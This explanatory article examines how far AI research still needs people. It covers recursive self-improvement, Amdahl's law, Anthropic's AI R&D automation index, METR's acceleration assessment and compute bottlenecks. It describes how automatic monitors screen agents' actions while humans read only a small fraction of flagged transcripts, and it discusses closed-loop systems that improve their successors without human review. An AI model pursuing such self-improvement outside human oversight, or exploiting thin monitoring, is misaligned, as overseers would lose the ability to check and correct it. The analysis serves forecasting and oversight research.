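# What keeps AI research dependent on humans: computing power, evaluation, grounding, choice of direction and self-reinforcing error

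## How AI models are built, and what it means to need people for it

AI research and development is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. For most of the field's history people did all of it, but AI systems now do a growing part, including writing code, running experiments and helping to analyse the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this shift AI R&D automation. It seems to have sped up AI development already. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had improved its test scores as much in one year as it previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR attached substantial uncertainty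 to that figure and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it.

Some forecasters expect AI systems to build their own successors before long, without human involvement. Others think at least one part of the work will still require people, or that something other than a shortage of researchers will hold AI systems back. Judging either view requires knowing what the work consists of.

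### From an idea to a released model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next.

Suppose a researcher suspects that more computer code in the training data would make a model better at reasoning. Testing this on a full-size model would cost far too much, so the researcher trains a few small models on the old data mixture and a few on the new one, and compares them. Many ideas fail at this point. The researcher tests those that pass on larger and larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute, as distinct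 from what a company uses for the final training run or for serving its users.

Meanwhile, other staff prepare the training data. They gather text, code and images, throw out duplicates and rubbish, pay specialists to write examples, and increasingly add synthetic data, which models generate.

Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a huge array of more or less random numbers. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more probable. This repeats on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Somebody has to watch the run for signs of failure, which Chan and colleagues describe as a tricky task involving many rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

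A pretrained model can continue a text, but it needs further training, called post-training, to be much use as an assistant. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score can come from a program that runs the model's code, from a person who compares two answers, or from a second model that imitates such a person. This requires a way to recognise the right answer, but nobody has to supply the answer itself. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international panel of scientists found that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that over 90% of the challenge of this phase is getting the last 1–3% of performance,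 especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

Before release, the company evaluates the model for safety as well as ability. Much of this relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. In SWE-bench, for example, a model must fix a real reported bug in a real software project, and the project's own tests are run to check the fix. Anthropic recounts that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, a benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones. Every benchmark is also only a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and Interconnects notes a long-standing gap between models that score higher on accuracy and models that users find more productive.

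Finally, somebody decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Users' behavior and complaints then suggest ideas for the next model, and the process starts again.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that a machine might run this cycle by itself is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, making the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

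The word "unquestionably" now looks too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that research by machines need not lead to an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the cycle may depend on some input that grows slowly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s and may have coined it. According to a summary of his 2008 view, reposted by the forum user MinibearRex in *Seq Rerun Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or take off once someone turns it on itself, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast this as a question about returns, meaning how much better an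 AI gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows without further help if k is above 1. The Chicago pile reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late. Without them, at the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration and not as an argument by analogy, but it separates two questions that people often merge, whether a process sustains itself and how fast it goes. An AI that could improve by rewriting its own software would be like the fast reaction, while one that had to wait for new chip factories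 would be more like the slow one.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the modern definition of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. METR finds agreement that the term involves feedback from models' capabilities to their improvement, but some writers apply it to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to fully autonomous development. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), contrasts a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, with a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. The weaker senses allow any amount of human work, so whether AI research depends on people is a question about the strict sense,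 in which each version of an AI helps to build a better one and no human work is necessary.

How near a given system comes to that depends on who checks the improvements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use a scale with three positions:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change.
- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal, such as a test suite, judges the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy.
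- Closed loop: the system produces, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong to the middle position. The practice that an OpenAI employee described to Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, seems to belong there too. In that practice, AI systems largely train new experimental models, but they run the experiments as people direct. A system can also complete one part of the process without people and still depend on them for another. A-Evolve-Training, one system in the survey, carried out the whole post-training of a mid-sized model over several weeks with no person in the loop, but people had set its objective and the range of changes it could try.

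A fixed procedure can produce better and better models without itself getting better at improving them, so a closed loop need not be recursive in any interesting way. The clean test is to give an earlier and a later version of the improving system the same starting model and the same budget, and see which produces the better successor. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) looked for such evidence in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 4 had made this comparison.

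### The slowest step

Most arguments that AI research will keep needing people have the same structure: making a better model takes a series of steps, AI cannot do at least one of them, and so people must do it, which limits how fast the whole process can go.

Computer scientists know the arithmetic behind the last part as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

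1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days, and let AI do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9. People do the remaining 10 days' worth at the old speed, so the project takes 10.9 days and the speed-up is about 9, not 100. The human tenth of the work now fills more than nine-tenths of the time. Making the AI ten times faster again barely helps, since the speed-up only creeps from 9.2 to 9.9. Even an infinitely fast AI could not take it past 10.

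Once Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Interconnects describes a similar limit on supervision. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, and some can make use of thirty or forty, but few people could think up 300 tasks for agents every day.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a fixed human share of the work, which is the point in dispute. If AI took over nine of the ten days of work still done by people, the project would take just under two days and the speed-up would rise from 9 to 50. AI can take over this work gradually. Anthropic, for example, now has Claude read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People can also do less of their part, for example by reviewing one change in ten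 and accepting more mistakes. Or the method can change, so that a hundred cheap experiments replace one carefully chosen by a person.

The share can also grow. Chan and colleagues warn that AI may make more errors than people do, or produce results that are harder for people to understand. If checking took twice as long, the 10 human days would become 20 and the speed-up would fall below 5.

Progress could still be fast if the speed-up is capped, since research at nine times the old pace would be extraordinary. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose directions well, each researcher will steer far more work than before and progress will still accelerate. Lambert considers similar frictions and expects progress to be closer to linear. They disagree about what share of the work won't be sped up and how that share will change over time, and Amdahl's law can't answer either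 question.

### Speed, ability and permanence

A limit on the speed of AI research can exist without a need for people, and the reverse is also true. An experiment that occupies its chips for two weeks delays an AI researcher as long as it would a human one, but gives no person anything to do. If a company required a director's signature before each training run, a person would be indispensable but would add almost no delay.

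Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster whom Cunningham also quotes, distinguishes three levels of AI capability by asking what would happen if all the people left. At "adequacy", AI systems could just barely keep research going without them. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without people. The field strictly needs people only below adequacy. Between adequacy and supremacy, they are useful, perhaps very useful, but research could continue without them.

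People may remain involved in AI research because AI cannot do their part, or because somebody has decided it should not. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, and add that companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Chan and colleagues raise the option of governments requiring a minimum of human involvement. The heads of AI companies may also prefer to keep control of computing budgets worth billions of dollars, a source of friction that, according to Interconnects, is expected never to go away. None of these reasons shows that a machine could not do the job. An in-between case is a decision to keep people involved because nobody can tell whether the AI's judgement is good enough to rely on.

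How long a limit lasts also matters. Anthropic suggests in an essay that research taste, the ability to predict which problems, ideas and experiments will prove worthwhile, may be something AI systems fail at for a while and then get good at, as happened with explaining jokes. It also allows that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. A list of what current models do badly is not enough to tell which is right. A limit is lasting only if better models would run into it too, for a reason such as a physical constraint or a mathematical result about systems that learn only from themselves.

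Five constraints come up again and again in this debate:

- Experiments need computing power, and behind it chips, electricity and buildings, which clever reasoning alone does not supply.
- Improvement needs a trustworthy measure of what counts as better, and such measures are much stronger for code and mathematics than for, say, the importance of a research question.
- Learning about the world needs grounding, which is correction by information that does not come from the model itself.
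- Someone or something has to choose which problems to pursue and what the resulting AI is meant to achieve.
- A model that learns from its own output or its own judgements can reinforce its mistakes, so that it becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

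## What AI systems and people each do in AI research in 2026

How much each of these constraints limits AI research depends on how much of the work AI systems already do. Outsiders know about this mainly from what AI companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these releases as patchy and voluntary, and calls the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI R&D. Much of the detailed evidence concerns one company, Anthropic.

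### Code and productivity

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, meaning code accepted for actual use. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and other software automatically generated part of the rest.

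In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat for four years until it began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them, so counting them as four years of labour saved would be misleading.

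In March 2026, Anthropic avoided this problem in a poll of 130 research staff by asking only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, its framing, its coarse answer options and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no". The March poll's larger sample helps with the criticism of sample size, but all 130 people could still have misjudged their productivity in the same direction.

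In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Six months earlier, it had succeeded at only about 26% of them. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

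The 76% is uncertain, though, because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. It counted a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed would therefore count as a success.

### Anthropic's automation index

Writing code is only part of research, so a measure of AI R&D automation has to cover the rest of the work too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures on the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

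For the first, Anthropic adopted a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through AI assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, says that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

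To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating Claude. A separate copy may catch careless mistakes, but it probably shares many of the same misconceptions about what counts as leading a piece of work. The sample is also a problem, because tasks that people write down are easier to find than a conversation in which two researchers drop an idea. The method could easily miss some of the work that AI does least.

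The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts as AI-led only once it crosses a threshold, and many tasks can approach that threshold together and then cross it within a few months. The same could happen at the threshold for full autonomy, so the 0% in that category isn't much of a guide to how far away full autonomy is. The 0% also doesn't separate what Claude can't do from what Anthropic doesn't let it do, since a company that supervised everything would score zero however capable its models were.

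The people doing that supervision already read little of the agents' work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. An automatic monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors examine finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and the rest of the checking is automatic. In the terms introduced earlier, people are on the loop rather than in it.

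### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to find out whether the work is getting faster, which an index of who does it doesn't measure. It had better access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

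METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised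 by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to argue. Those scores also helped raise the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a recent model.

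Even if the acceleration is real, AI might not be the cause. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onward. It seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can evidently speed up progress on these measures without AI doing any more of the research.

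METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't examine them. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

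METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that a majority of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted. Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

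METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR considered or how it ruled them out. The finding concerns only speed, since people still set the goals and judged the results when Anthropic achieved the acceleration.

Anthropic had been close to the same estimate for some time. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Anthropic's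 safety policy treats a factor of two as a warning threshold if AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's staff now say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that progress has only doubled. Cotra argues that the figures are compatible.

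Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If the two have contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast (1 + 1 becomes 3 + 1). Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share in it. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and only labour gets faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up about ten times.

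This calculation is rough and depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. Anthropic had earlier reached a very different answer, estimating that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the staff's own estimate of fourfold was right. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was very sceptical of this and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. It read the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying that about an eightfold speed-up would be needed.

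These multipliers describe researchers who do everything faster, which is worth more than having the same multiple of researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. If Anthropic's conversion were right, METR's doubling would require more than three times the gain the staff reported. So either the conversion was much too pessimistic or progress hasn't doubled. Given the calculations above, it seems more likely that the conversion was too pessimistic. A productivity figure can't be used as a measure of progress until someone has settled how to convert it.

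### Automating tasks and automating the process

Even if Claude led every task on Anthropic's list instead of 26% of them, AI research still might not run by itself. AI automates a task when it completes a piece of work that someone has specified. For the whole process to be automated, every step from idea to released model would have to run without people, including deciding which tasks to do, fitting the results together and noticing when something has gone wrong.

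Measures of coding, engineering, research output and model progress are easy to confuse. Writing 80% of the code is not the same as doing 80% of the engineering, because engineers also decide what to build and whether to accept the result. Engineering is only part of research. More research output may not improve models proportionally, and getting better models sooner may not reduce the number of people needed.

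The gap matters partly because errors accumulate. If a project consisted of ten open-ended tasks, each with a 76% chance of success, and one failure spoiled the whole, it would succeed only about 6% of the time, compared with 90% if each task had a 99% chance. In real projects a failure is less likely to spoil the whole, since agents can test their work and try again. But someone or something has to notice the failure first, and success rates on separate tasks don't measure how well an AI system does this over a whole project.

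Claude's results are strongest where people have already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not mean that real training would speed up 52-fold.

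A project from April 2026 comes closer to covering the whole research process. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

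The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, so they did much more than write code on request. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Nobody could have learned this from the score alone, so someone had to care about more than the score.

Anthropic similarly describes the remaining human advantage as choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It has early evidence that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). People could choose to keep making the decisions about scaling, pausing and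 deployment even if the models would make them well.

In the same September 2026 account, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, though OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI intends this system to work under human supervision too, so it could meet the goal without showing that AI research can proceed without people.

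## Experiments and the computing power they need

If OpenAI or another company built an automated researcher and ran a million copies of it, the copies might have many ideas for better training methods. They would still have to find out which ideas work, which usually means training models and comparing them. That takes chips, and the company would own no more chips than before.

Some sceptics think this would hold research back however clever the copies were. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, lays out their argument before disputing it. In premises, it goes roughly like this:

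1. Researchers can't tell by reasoning alone which ideas will improve a model, so they have to test them.
2. Tests use computing power.
3. Computing power and cognitive labour (the thinking and coding part of research, whether people or AI systems do it) are complements, meaning that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.
4. So on a fixed stock of chips, research has a maximum speed, and no number of AI researchers can push it higher.

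The sceptics add that ideas get harder to find. Once the AI researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can, each further discovery takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows.

The argument is directed at the software-only intelligence explosion, a hypothetical self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Assuming a fixed stock isolates how much thinking can achieve by itself. In practice the stock keeps growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

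Most ideas need testing, and tests use chips. The dispute is mainly about whether ideas and computing power are complements, and how strongly.

### A formula for the ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning gains in capability from better methods and data with computing power held fixed. L is cognitive labour and K is experiment compute. All three are multiples of today's level, so today each equals 1. Forethought sets α, the weight on labour, at 0.5.

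The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is below 0, which puts σ below 1, and substitutes if ρ is above 0. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes L^α × K^(1 − α), the Cobb–Douglas case.

If ρ = −0.2 and experiment compute stays at 1, ten times the labour makes L^ρ equal to 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. Half of that plus half of 1 is about 0.815, and raising this to the power −5 gives 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. A thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast, and a million times makes it about 24 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 0.5^−5, or 32.

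The ceiling rises quickly as ρ approaches 0. The table gives the speed of algorithmic progress relative to today for several values of ρ, with experiment compute fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

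So the effect of a ceiling depends on how high it is. A ceiling of 2 would make an explosion impossible, but one of 1,024 might never matter. The ceiling is also proportional to the company's experiment compute, so doubling that compute raises it from 32 to 64.

The table also shows why early experience won't reveal which value of ρ is right. At ten times today's labour, every value from −0.4 to 0 gives a speed-up between 2.4 and 3.2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress finely enough to tell these apart. The differences become large enough to measure only as labour grows further.

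Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. They concluded that, if AI research were similar, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reports that estimates of ρ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

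### What AI companies' spending suggests

Data from factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method is to look at how companies respond to prices. Over that decade computing power became far cheaper compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by shifting heavily towards compute. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation, where H is the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of compute:

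ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

In the equation, σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Its estimated value is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make the two strong substitutes. On that estimate, limited compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version. As models get bigger, a test of a given size may become less informative, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest models. The second input in this version is the number of such near-frontier experiments, which they calculate by dividing experiment compute by the compute used for training. The estimate for σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments achieves nothing.

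The same data can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the price is measured per unit of compute or per near-frontier experiment. In both versions, the companies spent a shrinking share of their research budget on wages and a growing share on computing. A unit of compute had become cheaper, and buyers who devote more of their budget to something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else. But a near-frontier experiment had become more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. When the share spent on something grows as its price rises, buyers probably can't do without it.

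Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains part of its very close fit. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

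Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first has better data, but taking account of the size of frontier models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version described research correctly. Their work is most useful for showing that the disagreement is about what research needs. If it needs chips, there may be no ceiling, because chips have become cheap and companies have used them freely, but if it needs large experiments, there may be a hard ceiling.

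### Objections to the ceiling

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from other industries. One of his reasons is that the studies behind those estimates typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over so wide a range.

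The studies also measure the effect of adding workers to a business, not of making its workers smarter or faster at thinking. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is right, that change alone would take a company past the ceiling that the manufacturing figure implies.

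Another reason is that production methods can adapt over time. A factory that suddenly gets many new workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years it may find methods that suit a larger workforce. The economist Chad Jones proposed this to explain why ρ seems to be near 0 over long periods even when short-term studies find lower values. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they would need to test the new arrangements, and some of those tests would take compute.

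Davidson also objects that K shouldn't stay fixed even if the number of chips does. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so better software allows more experiments as well as more researchers. The sceptic can answer that the frontier moves too. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm improves the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

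Davidson replies that this answer would have led to a wrong prediction about the past. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If those experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson thinks it did not.

I think a sceptic has two ways out.

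Progress may not really have kept its pace. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some of them by close to a factor of ten. Estimates that uncertain could miss a slowdown. Alternatively, the inputs may be only mild complements. AI companies hired many more researchers over the same decade, and with a ρ of −0.2, say, the extra labour could have made up for the missing experiments. So the history counts against the extreme version, in which researchers without large experiments are useless, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

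Davidson also argues that unlimited cognitive labour could greatly speed up AI progress, because a company could use it to design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise all its software. Most of these options have no close equivalent in manufacturing. Davidson finds it implausible that together they would speed up progress less than 10 times, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30 times. These are informed guesses, but they give a sceptic who starts with a different guess no reason to change it, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum speed-up.

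Finally, the formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research as a whole. But there may be several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around an existing model or using better training data, and some may need few compute-intensive experiments. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every route.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that the efficiency of AI software could improve by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. According to Forethought, it makes little difference in the early stages whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. That seems to understate the difference a little, because with a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0.

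### When small experiments mislead

Several of these objections depend on replacing large experiments with small ones, which Whitfill and Wu's model allows for. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But a constant advantage raises a ceiling without removing it. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to get better and better at predicting large results from small ones.

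Some improvements make that difficult because they bring substantial gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model is active for each piece of text. In the example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A researcher with only enough computing power for the small run would see a 10% gain, might well attribute it to chance, and could drop one of the best ideas available.

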